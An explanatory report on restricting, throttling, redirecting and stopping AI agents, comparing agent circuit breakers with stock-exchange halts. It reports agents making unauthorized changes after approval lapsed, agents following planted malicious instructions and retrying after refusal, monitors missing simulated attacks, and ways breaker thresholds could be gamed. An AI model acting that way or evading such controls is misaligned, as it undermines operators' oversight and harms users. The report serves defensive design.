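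*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) provides stronger evidence that agents cannot be relied on to notice on their own that a change is no longer authorized. Santos-Grueiro gave five language models tasks and told them they could make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. When nobody told the models, most runs ended in an unauthorized change, including 25 of 36 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30 of 36 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Timely notice reduced these counts to one and zero, but two smaller models still made 10 and 15 unauthorized changes even with notice.

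A recheck just before the action narrows the gap without closing it, since the owner can withdraw approval between the recheck and the action. Santos-Grueiro closed it by making the check and the change a single indivisible operation. In one test, models attempted 131 changes, and the system applied all 62 that had a current approval and refused the other 69. When separate services handled approvals and changes, the whole sequence typically took about 50 milliseconds. Competition between agents was a much bigger problem than this delay. When sixteen agents tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded, because its change made the other fifteen approvals out of date.

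Where a final check of this kind is impossible, an approval can carry an expiry time. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, estimate how long an approval will last as

lifetime = distance from the limit / recent average change per step

A $4,800 claim is $200 below the $5,000 limit. If estimates have recently moved by $50 a day, the expiry rule keeps the approval valid for four days. In five simulated systems, including a network of connected devices and marketplace software, between 3.4% and 24.7% of correct approvals were no longer valid eight steps later. The expiry rule reduced this to between 0% and 1.8%. In the one system where the researchers also measured performance, the rule did not reduce it, while a fixed time limit for all approvals made it clearly worse. However, the rule relies on gradual change and would not have caught a jump from $4,800 to $7,200 on the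 second day.

Asking for approval again too often creates a different risk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that tired reviewers start to grant broad permissions and never revisit them. An operator can reduce the number of requests by tracking only the facts an approval depends on. When Bhadane and colleagues added 10 to 20 irrelevant events to each of five cases, a system that reacted to every change reconsidered its decisions 74 times and cancelled five valid approvals. A system that tracked only the relevant facts reconsidered no decisions and cancelled no valid approvals, but it relied on the researchers to list those facts correctly. If the list omits a fact that later changes, an outdated approval stays in force.

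## Choosing how far to restrict an agent

When the invoice agent's breaker tripped, the platform stopped all of the agent's work, although most of its payments were still correct. A milder response would have kept more of that work going. Besides suspending an agent, an operator can charge it more, slow it down, hold its actions for a while, have a person approve them, or steer it towards a safer action.

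### From local limits to a full pause

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose arranging a circuit breaker's responses in tiers. The breaker would monitor for volatility, a rapid rise in transactions between agents, a group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or a jump in the rate at which agents create new tools. The mildest responses raise the cost of each transaction or limit how often agents may call a service, and they apply only to very active agents or one part of the market. The strongest response pauses all non-essential agent activity.

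A halt automatically triggers an analysis of the anomaly. Full operation may resume once the analysis has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, the operator has contained it. Unlike the timed halts on stock exchanges, this halt has no deadline, so a slow analysis could keep a healthy market closed.

Tomašev and colleagues proposed this scheme but did not test it. They also did not set the thresholds for moving from one tier to the next or define which activity is essential. Estimates of how much useful work each tier would prevent therefore have to come from other evidence.

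### Fees and throttles

A fee discourages actions that harm others, but does not forbid them. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a database shared by many agents. An agent would pay a high fee for adding text that is 95% redundant, while one that adds new, verifiable information would pay little. The redundant text makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. They also suggest a tiny tax on every interaction between agents to discourage floods of offers and requests, though they warn that this has its own risks.

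A flat fee removes the least profitable work first, whether or not it is harmful. Suppose the bookkeeping platform charged 50 cents per payment. Agents that earn 30 cents per small invoice would stop handling small invoices, but a fraudster collecting $490 would have little reason to stop. The fee would not affect the drifted agent's behaviour either, unless its owner looked into the rising bill and found the fault.

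A throttle limits how often or how much an agent may act without stopping it. In the invented market, halving a drifted agent's speed prevents two harmful tasks an hour and loses three acceptable ones, while suspending it prevents four and loses six. The ratio of harmful tasks prevented to acceptable tasks lost is the same, so a throttle is no more selective than a suspension.

Throttling an agent helps when evidence of harm arrives late. If complaints take a day, a drifted agent working nonstop does 96 harmful tasks before its score starts to rise, compared with 48 at half speed. The operator has to apply the throttle on an early, less reliable signal, such as a drop in supplier-list look-ups. If evidence arrives immediately, throttling helps little, because detection takes about seven tasks at either speed.

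An owner can get around per-agent limits by running more agents. *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Fernandez, 2026) simulated a market with three owners, one of whom ran eight of the twelve agents. Equal limits per agent gave that owner two-thirds of all permitted actions, while equal limits per owner held it to one-third. However, equal limits per owner also restrict an honest firm that runs many agents because it has many customers. Useful work is lost if smaller firms then leave part of their quotas unused.

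### Delays and human approval

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, pairs tiered breakers with mandatory transaction delays. The breakers pause or slow agents when monitoring shows that many are acting in unison. The delays come between an agent's decision and its effect on the market.

The delay is meant to address crowds of shopping agents that all react to the same price. One insurer makes a small cut, and thousands of agents switch to it. The insurer then raises its price, so the agents all move to the next cheapest, which does the same. A delay gives companies, regulators and other agents more time to respond. This framework is also untested, and the benefit depends on how agents use the time. If they all wait an hour and then act on the old price, they will still switch at the same time.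 Rechecking the price before acting, or giving agents different waiting times, would probably work better.

A delay can also limit the harm from a single drifted agent. The breaker based on a model judge's flags needed about 15 tasks to detect drift, which is 90 minutes at ten tasks an hour. If every task waited two hours before taking effect, on average the breaker would trip while the operator could still cancel all the harmful tasks. A breaker that relies on complaints would gain nothing, because delaying a misdirected payment also delays the supplier's complaint that the money hasn't arrived.

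In a market that handles 1,000 tasks an hour, a two-hour delay keeps 2,000 tasks waiting, but after the first two hours the market still completes 1,000 an hour. However, the delay slows every agent, including those that work properly. An urgent trade may be worthless two hours later, and a job with five sequential steps takes ten hours longer. If the market also uses a shared budget, each waiting payment keeps part of that budget reserved for longer.

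Reid and colleagues also suggest clearance periods, which let owners cancel a deal after their agents have agreed to it. In their example, a buyer lowers an agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 partway through a negotiation for servers, but the agent relies on the old limit and closes a deal above the new one. A clearance period would give the buyer time to cancel. It would also burden the seller, which has to keep the servers available for a sale that may fall through.

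Human approval can block harmful actions and let acceptable ones continue, but Reid and colleagues note that it makes a system slower and harder to scale. At five minutes per task, a market with 1,000 tasks an hour would need about 83 reviewers working continuously to approve every task. Tomašev and colleagues add that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate its reviewers.

Approval is more practical as a response to a trip. Reviewing one agent's ten tasks an hour would take a person 50 minutes. With the earlier CUSUM limit of 7, the market has about 21 trips a week, 20 of them false. If each investigation lasted an hour and a person approved the agent's tasks during it, the approvals would take about 17.5 hours a week.

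### Tightening the limit as drift grows

An operator can also replace separate tiers with a continuous rule that increases the restriction as measured drift grows. Fernandez, who also wrote the *Agent Control Protocol*, tested such a rule on ten simulated 1,000-step sequences of actions, all of which contained drift.

The drift score runs from 0 to 1. The mix of tools that an agent uses makes up 40% of it, and the monitor compares this mix with the one recorded at admission. Two other measures make up the rest. Once the score reaches 0.20, the system suppresses risky actions in proportion to

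*K* · *D*

where *D* is the score and *K* is a strength setting of 0.5. Read as a fraction, this means that the system suppresses 10% of risky actions at a score of 0.20. Even at the maximum score of 1 it would suppress only half, so an operator would still need to suspend badly drifted agents.

With this feedback, the long-run score was 0.128 on average. Without it, the score reached 0.419. Fernandez also offers a proof that such a system settles down. In each round, the remaining drift shrinks to a fraction ρ of its previous size, and the monitor's error is added:

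next score ≤ ρ · current score + error

The formula has no term for new drift, so it does not cover an agent whose behaviour keeps getting worse. The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. By its definition, ρ is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, but the paper gives 0.70. It then treats the measured ratio of the two scores, 0.31, as close to ρ², which is 0.56 if ρ is 0.75 and 0.49 if ρ is 0.70.

A synthetic score can show that the feedback changes the quantity it was designed to change, but not that it reduces harm. If the monitor calculates the score from actions that went through, suppressing unusual actions lowers the score automatically, even if the agent would still attempt them. The experiment didn't measure harm, and Fernandez doesn't report how many actions the system suppressed or how many of those were useful. The system could have suppressed almost no useful work, or a great deal, when the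 score dropped from 0.419 to 0.128.

The score can also rise when an agent has not changed. Fernandez shows that an agent that receives more than its fair share of work can enter situations it did not meet at admission, which changes the mix of tools it uses. A proportional rule could therefore restrict an agent just because it had become popular. When an agent gets too little work, the monitor has fewer actions to judge, so detecting drift takes longer, about twice as long at half the fair share.

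A low score should not automatically loosen a restriction either. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight of them all ten times. A rule that loosened restrictions whenever the monitoring raised no alarm would have given the agents behind those missed attacks more freedom.

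### Redirecting an agent to a safer action

Redirection blocks a harmful action but lets the agent try another way to complete the task. *OSGuard*, a benchmark for agents that operate computers, includes a typical version:

1. The agent proposes an action, and a guard compares it with the user's instruction and the current screen.
2. The guard allows the action or blocks it as unsafe or unrelated to the task.
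3. If it blocks the action, it returns a short explanation, and the agent proposes another action from the same point.
4. If the guard approves none of a limited number of proposals, the run ends and counts as a failure.

*OSGuard* (2026) uses the explanation to guide the agent's next attempt. On the bookkeeping platform, the guard could tell the agent that an account is not on the supplier list and instruct it to ask the shop to confirm the change. The agent could then continue with its other invoices while waiting for a reply.

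The security company Check Point compared this approach with plain blocking. According to the Finnish trade publication ETN, offering a safe alternative stopped attacks about as well as blocking did, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did without any safeguard. ETN gives no figures or sample size, and Check Point ran the tests in a research setting, not on a commercial product. Check Point also has a financial interest in the result, because it sells a system for controlling agents while they run, according to Gadget's *Check Point targets agentic risks*.

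Academic research supports the same conclusion. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks how data moves through an agent's work and checks those movements against written policies. When an action breaks a policy, the system sends the agent feedback specific to that policy and situation. On the AgentDyn benchmark, no attacks succeeded, and agents completed more tasks than they did with no defence.

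Blocking alone can prevent agents from completing much of their legitimate work. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a guard that blocks any tool call failing its formally verified checks. Across six areas of work, the guard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 59.9% to 2.5%, but it also reduced the success rate on legitimate tasks from 60.2% to 24.3%. In travel, finance and legal work, agents completed no legitimate tasks.

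A guard's effect on harm and throughput depends heavily on how accurately it chooses what to block. In *CT0* (2026), unguarded agents completed 23 of 32 legitimate tasks, and attackers succeeded in 16 of 64 attempts. With one guard, successful attacks fell to 4, but the agents completed only 13 tasks. With another, successful attacks fell to 2, and the agents completed 22 tasks. An operator comparing redirection with blocking therefore has to use equally accurate guards, or any difference in results may come from the guards' accuracy instead of from redirection.

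Agents may also recover from a block. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), one guard blocked 7.1% of the calls it checked, and only 2.6% of legitimate runs encountered a block. Of all runs with a block, 91.7% still reached the safe outcome the researchers had specified, though some of these may have ended safely only because the guard stopped the harmful action.

The mildest form of redirection is a reminder. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) tested a one-line reminder on an agent in 32 situations without an attack. The agent still made a tool call every time, and it called the intended function in 94% of cases. A reminder that disrupts the agent's work this little can stay on permanently, so a false alarm does very little harm.

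Some interventions reduce harm mainly by making agents do less. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested a method that strengthens a model's internal tendency to refuse. At the strongest setting that still produced coherent output, the method removed 82% to 90% of legitimate tool calls in three models. With each of the study's three interventions, at least half of the tool calls were still unsafe whenever the model used tools on more than a tenth of prompts. An operator who counted only unsafe calls would have seen a large improvement and missed the loss of legitimate calls.

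Redirection also has risks. In *ALTSTEER* (2026), steering a model towards helpful alternatives without a firm refusal led it to offer a simple example of the attack the user had requested. The study involved written answers, but an agent could similarly replace a forbidden payment with two smaller ones. The guard therefore has to check the alternative as strictly as the original action.

Explanations can also help an attacker. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding a breaker's trigger conditions so that agents cannot game them. A fraudster who knew that the invoice breaker tripped at five strange accounts could stop at four. But a sound agent needs an explanation to correct its mistake. Check Point recommends stopping an agent automatically and at once if an attacker has taken it over. It reserves redirection for what it considers the more common problem, an agent that takes forbidden steps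 to finish its assigned task.

### Suspending only part of an agent's work

Suspension bars an agent from acting until the operator clears it. This prevents the most harm from that agent but also stops its useful work. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* notes that shutting down a model can disrupt critical services that depend on it. ETN reports that Check Point also warns that users may try to get around safeguards that interrupt their work too readily.

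The operator can limit this loss by suspending only the access involved in the problem. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes a product from Straiker that can cut off an agent's access to particular tools or data, suspend the agent, or take it offline completely. On the bookkeeping platform, removing the agent's right to pay accounts outside the supplier list would have stopped the forged payments and still let the agent pay known suppliers.

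Agents can still do most of their useful work when their permissions are limited. *SkillGuard* (2026) restricts what agents can do while using add-on instructions called skills. It reduced success on legitimate tasks by 6.5% overall, with no change on Gemini CLI or Claude Code and a slight drop on Codex. Operators should therefore test a permission limit on each type of agent, because a limit that doesn't affect one agent may block something another needs.

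### Matching the response to the risk

A simple calculation shows when to suspend an agent during a review. Let *q* be the share of its tasks likely to be harmful, *L* the average residual loss from a harmful task, and *v* the value of an acceptable task that no other agent would do. Suspension prevents more loss than it causes if

*q* · *L* > (1 − *q*) · *v*

which is the same as *q* > *v* / (*L* + *v*).

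Suppose an acceptable task is worth $10 and a harmful one loses $100. Suspending the agent then saves money if more than 9.1% of its tasks are likely to be harmful. In the invented market, sound agents do harm in 1% of tasks and drifted ones in 40%, so the operator needs to be at least 21% sure that the agent has drifted. With the lower CUSUM limit, the agent had drifted in only one trip in 21, so it should keep working under a milder restriction during the review. With the higher limit, it had drifted in nearly half of trips, and suspension would be the better choice.

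If a harmful task loses $500 instead, the required confidence falls to about 2.5%, and suspension is worthwhile under either limit. If other agents have time to take over the work, *v* is close to zero, and suspension is almost always worthwhile.

If the values are fixed, this calculation always favours either full suspension or none. Milder responses are useful because they change the values. A delay reduces *L* by keeping harm reversible for longer, and approval or redirection can stop harmful tasks without stopping acceptable ones. The matches below are based on this reasoning and the evidence above, but they have not been tested as a set.

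| Severity of the harm | Can the operator undo it? | Confidence in the signal | Response | Main cost in useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Low | Reminder or small fee | A fee may end low-paid tasks |
| Low | Yes | High | Redirection, or removal of one permission | Tasks that need the blocked action |
| Low per task, but growing | Partly | Low until complaints arrive | Throttle | Good and bad tasks in equal proportion |
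| High | Only before it takes effect | Low | Delay, with a check during the wait | Urgent tasks and jobs with many steps |
| High | No | Low | Human approval of each risky action | Tasks that wait for a reviewer |
| High | No | High, or signs of a takeover | Suspension | All the agent's good work until it is cleared |

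## Halting a whole market: the evidence from stock exchanges

The responses described so far restrict one agent at a time. An operator may need a market-wide halt, which stops all or nearly all participants, if many agents go wrong together or if the operator cannot tell which ones are at fault. Stock exchanges have had rules for such halts since 1988, so they provide the longest record from real markets.

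### The present US rules

The US limits described earlier are falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a system checks the index every second, and the 7% and 13% limits can each stop trading only once a day. The group consists of exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator, with advisers from firms such as BlackRock and Citadel Securities.

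The exchanges found these limits by trial and error. In 1988 they set the first limit at a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones index, which was then 12%. As the index rose, 250 points became a smaller percentage of it. The exchanges raised the limit to 350 points in early 1997, but when the breaker first tripped, on 27 October that year, 350 points was only 4.54%. Trading resumed after half an hour, the index lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, and the second limit closed the market for the day. SEC staff later found little evidence that buyers had been running out.

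The exchanges then switched to percentages and set the first limit at 10%. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% within 15 minutes and rebounded without reaching that limit, so in 2012 the exchanges lowered it to 7%. An agent market that halts at a fixed number of disputed payments a day would have the same problem as the 1988 rule, because that number would be a smaller share of all payments as the market grew.

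Single stocks have price bands. For a large company whose trades over the last five minutes averaged $25, the band is 5% either way, so nobody may trade the stock below $23.75 or above $26.25. If the lowest asking price drops to $23.75, the stock enters a "limit state". If that offer has been neither filled nor cancelled 15 seconds later, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states in 2025 and 10,763 pauses, or about one pause for every nine limit states. The band therefore blocks individual trades first, and the breaker pauses the stock only if the limit state doesn't clear.

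The SEC has approved a different arrangement for the overnight trading that exchanges expect to start in December 2026. Under *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the bands are 20% wide on each side for most stocks, and reaching one does not automatically pause trading. An exchange can still halt a stock, but the stock then stays closed until the overnight session ends, when more buyers and sellers are likely to be trading.

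### What a halt is for, and what it costs

A halt gives traders time to find out whether there is real news behind a fall. Buyers who were not watching can notice the low price and place orders. Investors who borrowed money to buy shares can raise cash to meet margin calls (brokers' demands for more collateral) instead of selling immediately. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares a falling market to a bank run, in which people rush to get out because they expect others to do the same. The presidential commission on the 1987 crash also supported planned halts because, without them, markets stop anyway when their systems fail.

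A halt first hurts people who need to sell and cannot. It also delays price discovery, in which trading turns news into prices. If the news really is bad, the price has to fall eventually, and traders know less in the meantime. According to a review by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, most theoretical models treat any stoppage as harmful for this reason. Halts look better in models where some traders know more than others.

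### How an approaching halt can speed up a fall

Traders may also rush to sell because a halt is near, and so trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed how it can arise even when each trader acts sensibly.

Suppose a fund has two blocks of shares to sell, and selling either one pushes the market down by one percentage point until new buyers arrive. The fund would normally sell one block now and the other in an hour. The market is already down 5%, so the first sale would take it to 6%, and it might recover before the second. But if trading stops at 7%, the fund could be left holding the second block, so it sells both at once. The market falls to 7% and the breaker trips. (The numbers are invented, but moving trades forward in this way is the mechanism in Subrahmanyam's model.)

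Subrahmanyam also considers a halt that stops both a large market and a smaller one linked to it. Traders move from the large market to the small one, which makes prices steadier but trading harder in the large market and has the opposite effect in the small one.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, trace the magnet effect to borrowing. Their argument runs in four steps:

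1. Optimistic investors borrow money to hold more shares. An investor with $50 of savings and $150 of debt owns $200 of shares and loses everything if they fall by 25%.
2. While the market is open, this investor can sell some shares after each small fall and keep the debt covered. During a halt, that is impossible, so carrying debt into a halt is dangerous.
3. As a halt approaches, optimists therefore sell to more pessimistic investors, who will buy only at a lower price.
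4. Everyone expects this, so close to the limit, a little bad news lowers the price more than it would in a market without a breaker.

In the model, price swings grow sharply near the limit, trading surges, and the market becomes more likely to reach the limit. Investors as a whole may end up better or worse off. Chen and colleagues report that market data support these predictions.

The choice of trigger may matter. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* also finds a magnet effect in theory, but the effect is weaker when trading halts at a set level of volatility (the size of price swings) than when it halts at a set price.

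### China's four-day breaker

China's circuit breaker took effect at the start of 2016 and covered share and derivatives trading in Shanghai and Shenzhen. According to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, a 5% move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day. The breaker closed the market early on 4 January, the first trading day of the year.

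On 7 January, the index reached the 5% limit at 9:42 a.m., twelve minutes after the opening, according to Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market’s plunge* (2016). Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and the index reached 7% about two minutes after that. This ended the day's trading after a total of 14 minutes, by the count in Quartz's *It took only 14 trading minutes to break China’s stock market today*. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. Its spokesman denied that the breaker was the main cause of the slump but said that it had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

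The last two minutes fit the magnet effect well. Only two percentage points separated a short pause from a closed market, so anyone who still wanted to sell had to hurry. The US limits of 1997 were also close together, and the MWCB Working Group reports a belief that this added to the selling after the first halt.

However, continuing bad news would have produced much the same pattern. By the end of 7 January, shares had fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the start of the year. In Hong Kong, which the breaker did not cover, they had fallen 7%, so some of the mainland fall probably had other causes. But Hong Kong has different companies and investors, so the gap between its fall and the mainland's does not measure the breaker's effect.

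Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, studied both days and found that the halts delayed price discovery and increased volatility. They also found that effects spread between A-shares and B-shares, two classes of stock in mainland companies. But two days are a small sample, and the breaker stopped share trading on both exchanges, so there were no unhalted mainland shares to compare with on those days.

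### Four US halts in March 2020

The US limits are further apart, and they first halted trading when the coronavirus pandemic hit the markets. The index fell 7% four times in eight trading days but never reached the 13% limit.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
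| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. It compared the four halt days with January 2020, a quiet month, and with the other days between 24 February and 1 May, when markets were also volatile. Prices moved more from second to second on the halt days than in either period, but this soon eased after trading resumed. The report is inconsistent about how far it eased. Its conclusions put volatility after the halts close to January's level, but its analysis puts it close to that of the other volatile days, which would mean the market was still under stress.

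Neither comparison shows what would have happened on the same days without a halt. Calmer moments tend to follow extreme ones, so prices might have settled just as quickly if trading had continued. The other volatile days are the better match, but the index did not fall by 7% on those days.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a stronger method, difference-in-differences, which measures how much stocks changed around the halts and subtracts the change in a comparison group over the same length of time. Since the halts stopped every US exchange, the comparison group must come from another day or another market, and the method works only if prices in both groups would have moved the same way without the halts. The study found larger price swings and wider spreads just after trading resumed. The spread is the gap between the best price a buyer offers and the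 best price a seller asks, and it widens when few people are willing to trade. The halts also increased trading volume, and traders bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest.

Research by the WFE, the exchanges' trade body, found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after the halts. The WFE has an interest in that result, but its study also found wider spreads, according to Investment Executive. Wider spreads made trading more expensive right after the halts, even in studies that found benefits overall.

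The evidence on the magnet effect is contradictory. The WFE found that traders held back just before halts, while the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the limit. The Working Group argues that the 7% limit did not attract prices, because the index fell further after each halt and settled at other levels. But the magnet effect concerns how fast prices fall before a halt, and on 16 March there was only one second of trading before the halt.

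Even a clear acceleration would prove little by itself, since a fast fall is more likely to reach 7% than a slow one. Researchers would need many days on which the index came close to the limit without reaching it. Between the introduction of the single-stock bands and the Working Group's report in March 2021, the index fell by at least 6% without reaching the limit on one day, 11 March 2020, when it fell by 6.07% before starting to rise.

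### When one safeguard sets off another

Pauses in single securities are far more common than market-wide halts. On 24 August 2015, S&P 500 futures fell by 5% before the opening, the most their exchange allowed, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). The index never reached the 7% limit, but 1,278 single-security pauses followed. They especially affected exchange-traded funds (ETFs). An ETF holds a basket of shares and itself trades like a share, so its price should stay close to the value of the basket. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, counted at least one pause in 302 of 1,569 ETFs.

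Other safeguards partly explain this. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, nearly half of the shares that ETFs held did not start trading at the opening on the New York Stock Exchange, because rules meant to prevent a crash delayed them. Without those prices, traders could not tell what an ETF was worth, and ETF prices dropped sharply and hit their own price bands. The delays cannot be the full explanation, because an ETF of Nasdaq-listed shares, which the New York delays did not affect, also swung wildly.

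Gerig and Murphy address the missing comparison by examining why trading paused in some ETFs and not others. They attribute the price swings to a jump in trading volume and a withdrawal of traders willing to take the other side. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) uses daily measures of market quality for 2015 to examine how the price bands and sudden shortages of willing traders affected linked options and futures markets. The SEC describes this analysis as exploratory.

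Reopening after a pause was also difficult. A stock or ETF reopens through an auction, in which the exchange collects orders and looks for one price at which to trade them. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reported that in 2015, collars, which limited how far that price could move, left orders unfilled.

In March 2020, two exchanges used collars with a rule for extending the auction when orders did not match, while Nasdaq did not yet have such a rule. After the market-wide halts that month, ETFs and similar products on the two exchanges were less likely than those on Nasdaq to pause again within 5 or 30 minutes. This evidence is suggestive, since the exchanges list different products. Nasdaq has since adopted the rule.

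### What carries over to agent markets

An exchange halts trading because of a price, which may correctly reflect bad news that the halt cannot change. A breaker based on conduct stops actions that are themselves harmful, such as payments to fraudsters, so it can reduce harm even if it does not calm the market. The mixed record of exchange halts is therefore equally weak evidence for and against conduct breakers.

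The magnet effect occurs only when participants can see the limit coming, their own actions bring it closer, and they would lose something by being stopped. All three conditions can hold for a market-wide breaker that counts transactions, as in the tiered proposal discussed earlier. If the bookkeeping platform announced that it would stop everyone at 2,000 payments an hour, shops with wages due that evening would tell their agents to pay immediately, and the count would climb faster. Hiding the limit would help only until agents worked out roughly where it was.

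A breaker that counts one agent's strange payments is much less exposed to a rush before it trips, because other agents cannot push that count up. A careless agent also has no reason to hurry, but a fraudster who controls an agent may try to take as much as possible before the breaker trips. A cap on the agent's total spending would limit that loss.

The evidence on spacing limits applies more directly to agents. If a platform slows every agent at one limit and stops them all at another just above it, reaching the first gives every agent a reason to finish quickly. The events of 1997 and 2016 both suggest leaving a wide gap between the two limits, although neither had a proper comparison.

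As in August 2015, one halt can trigger another when agents depend on each other. Suppose one agent reads invoices and another pays them. If the platform suspends the reader, the payer receives nothing and appears stalled, so a breaker that watches for a lack of progress may suspend it too. The operator can prevent this by not counting time spent waiting for inputs as a lack of progress.

Coordination between markets is harder to copy. US stock exchanges share one set of halt rules and open a conference call when a halt looks likely. Even so, in March 2020 the main futures exchange halted trading manually, about a minute late each time, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in those gaps. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts began. Competing agent platforms may have no common halt rule, so customers and agents could move to one that was still open. A platform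 also cannot cancel an email or bank transfer that has already gone out.

The two kinds of market differ most in how they reopen. A stock exchange can clear the orders that build up during a halt in one auction at a single price, because shares in the same company are interchangeable. Agents' tasks differ from one another, and each still has to be done. In the invented market, where 1,000 tasks arrive every hour and the agents can do 1,100, a 15-minute halt leaves 250 tasks waiting, and the backlog takes two and a half hours to clear. A platform that already assigns work by sealed bids could collect bids during the halt and match them all at once, but that would only decide who does the tasks, not get them done sooner.

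## Making the stop take effect and letting agents back in

Tripping a breaker only orders a stop, and harm continues until every system the agent can act through carries out that order. On Monday, the bookkeeping platform stopped giving the invoice agent new work and disabled its payment key. That was enough because the agent worked alone and had no other way to pay. An agent with helpers, scheduled payments or a second key could have kept paying fraudsters for the rest of the day.

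### From an order to a complete stop

A complete stop has five parts:

1. Every service in the market refuses new actions from the agent.
2. The operator withdraws the agent's credentials, including copies of its keys and sessions still open at a bank.
3. The services cancel actions already in the queue, such as a payment scheduled for Friday.
4. The operator extends the stop to sub-agents, background programs and other copies of the agent.
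5. Another agent takes over the unfinished work, or the operator undoes it.

A stop signal can easily miss programs that an agent has started. Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC*, tested software that supervises AI agents on computing clusters. Each of 16 agents launched its own physics simulation. In an early version, the stop signal reached the agent but not its simulation, which ran in a separate session. The software now finds every program descended from the agent and signals them all. Before killing them, it freezes them all and checks the list again, so that none can start a program that escapes.

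A sub-agent hired through a market is harder to find because it runs on someone else's machine. The platform has to record who hired whom so it can pass the stop along to the sub-agent. If the sub-agent also works for other customers, the platform should cancel only the tasks that came from the suspended agent.

How far a stop spreads depends on how closely the agents are linked. When Metere's software killed one of 16 linked processes in a simulation, the whole job ended, but when it killed one of 16 independent agents, the other 15 kept running.

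During a handover, another agent must not pay the same invoice while the result of the original payment is unknown.

### Why the switch must be outside the agent

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that an instruction to stop is worth little if the model can still use its tools.

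Metere's experiment shows why a stop should not depend on the agent's cooperation. In one run, he put malicious orders in two agents' instructions and in notes that two others read. Three of the four tried to launch forbidden jobs, and one tried again after a refusal. A gate outside the agents blocked every attempt. Across five runs, it blocked all 24 forbidden launches and allowed all 108 legitimate ones.

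The switch should also be one that nobody can tamper with by taking over the agent's machine. Metere assumes that an attacker who controls the machine controls any safeguard that exists only there. His design therefore keeps signing keys in a separate hardware device and spreads the power to grant permission across several coordinators.

### Commands and leases

An operator can stop an agent by command, for example by marking it as suspended on a list that every service checks. If the agent works under a lease, which is a permission that lapses unless the operator renews it, the operator can also stop the agent by not renewing the lease.

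| | Command | Lease |
|---|---|---|
| What stops the agent | An order that reaches every service it uses | The end of the lease |
| If the connection to the operator fails | The agent may continue | The agent stops |
| Longest delay | No limit if the order gets lost | The time left on the lease |
| Common cause of needless stops | Mistaken orders | Outages that outlast the lease |

In Metere's system, a supervisor program runs beside each agent and regularly sends the coordinators a signed message confirming that its security device is intact. At least three of the four coordinators must agree to renew a lease. Metere killed two coordinators while the 16 agents were working. All 16 agents paused 7.8 to 7.9 seconds later, when their 10-second leases ran out.

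The agents paused in less than ten seconds because each lease runs from when the supervisor sent its last accepted message and is shortened by a safety margin. While all the agents were paused, none sent a new request to its model, though one earlier request still completed. The agents resumed about two seconds after the coordinators restarted.

This test simulated a failure of the control system, so it did not measure how quickly the agents would obey an order. It also ran on a single machine, so messages did not have to cross a real network. Metere works for Enclawed, the company behind the software.

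The supervisors can also act immediately. When Metere simulated removing one agent's security device, its simulation was gone within 58 milliseconds. An operator can use both methods, sending a command for speed and relying on the lease if the command does not arrive.

A short lease stops agents sooner but makes them lose more work during an outage. If the renewal service fails for 30 seconds, agents with 10-second leases lose about 20 seconds of work. Agents with 60-second leases usually lose nothing, but one that has drifted could continue for up to a minute.

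Extra coordinators reduce the risk of a needless stop. In Metere's design, a group of two or three cannot renew leases if one fails, while a group of four can lose one and a group of seven can lose two. When he killed one of four, no process paused. But two dishonest coordinators out of four could still stop every process by refusing to sign. Their refusal left no proof the system could use to remove them, so only an operator could restart the work.

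### OpenAI's Control Room

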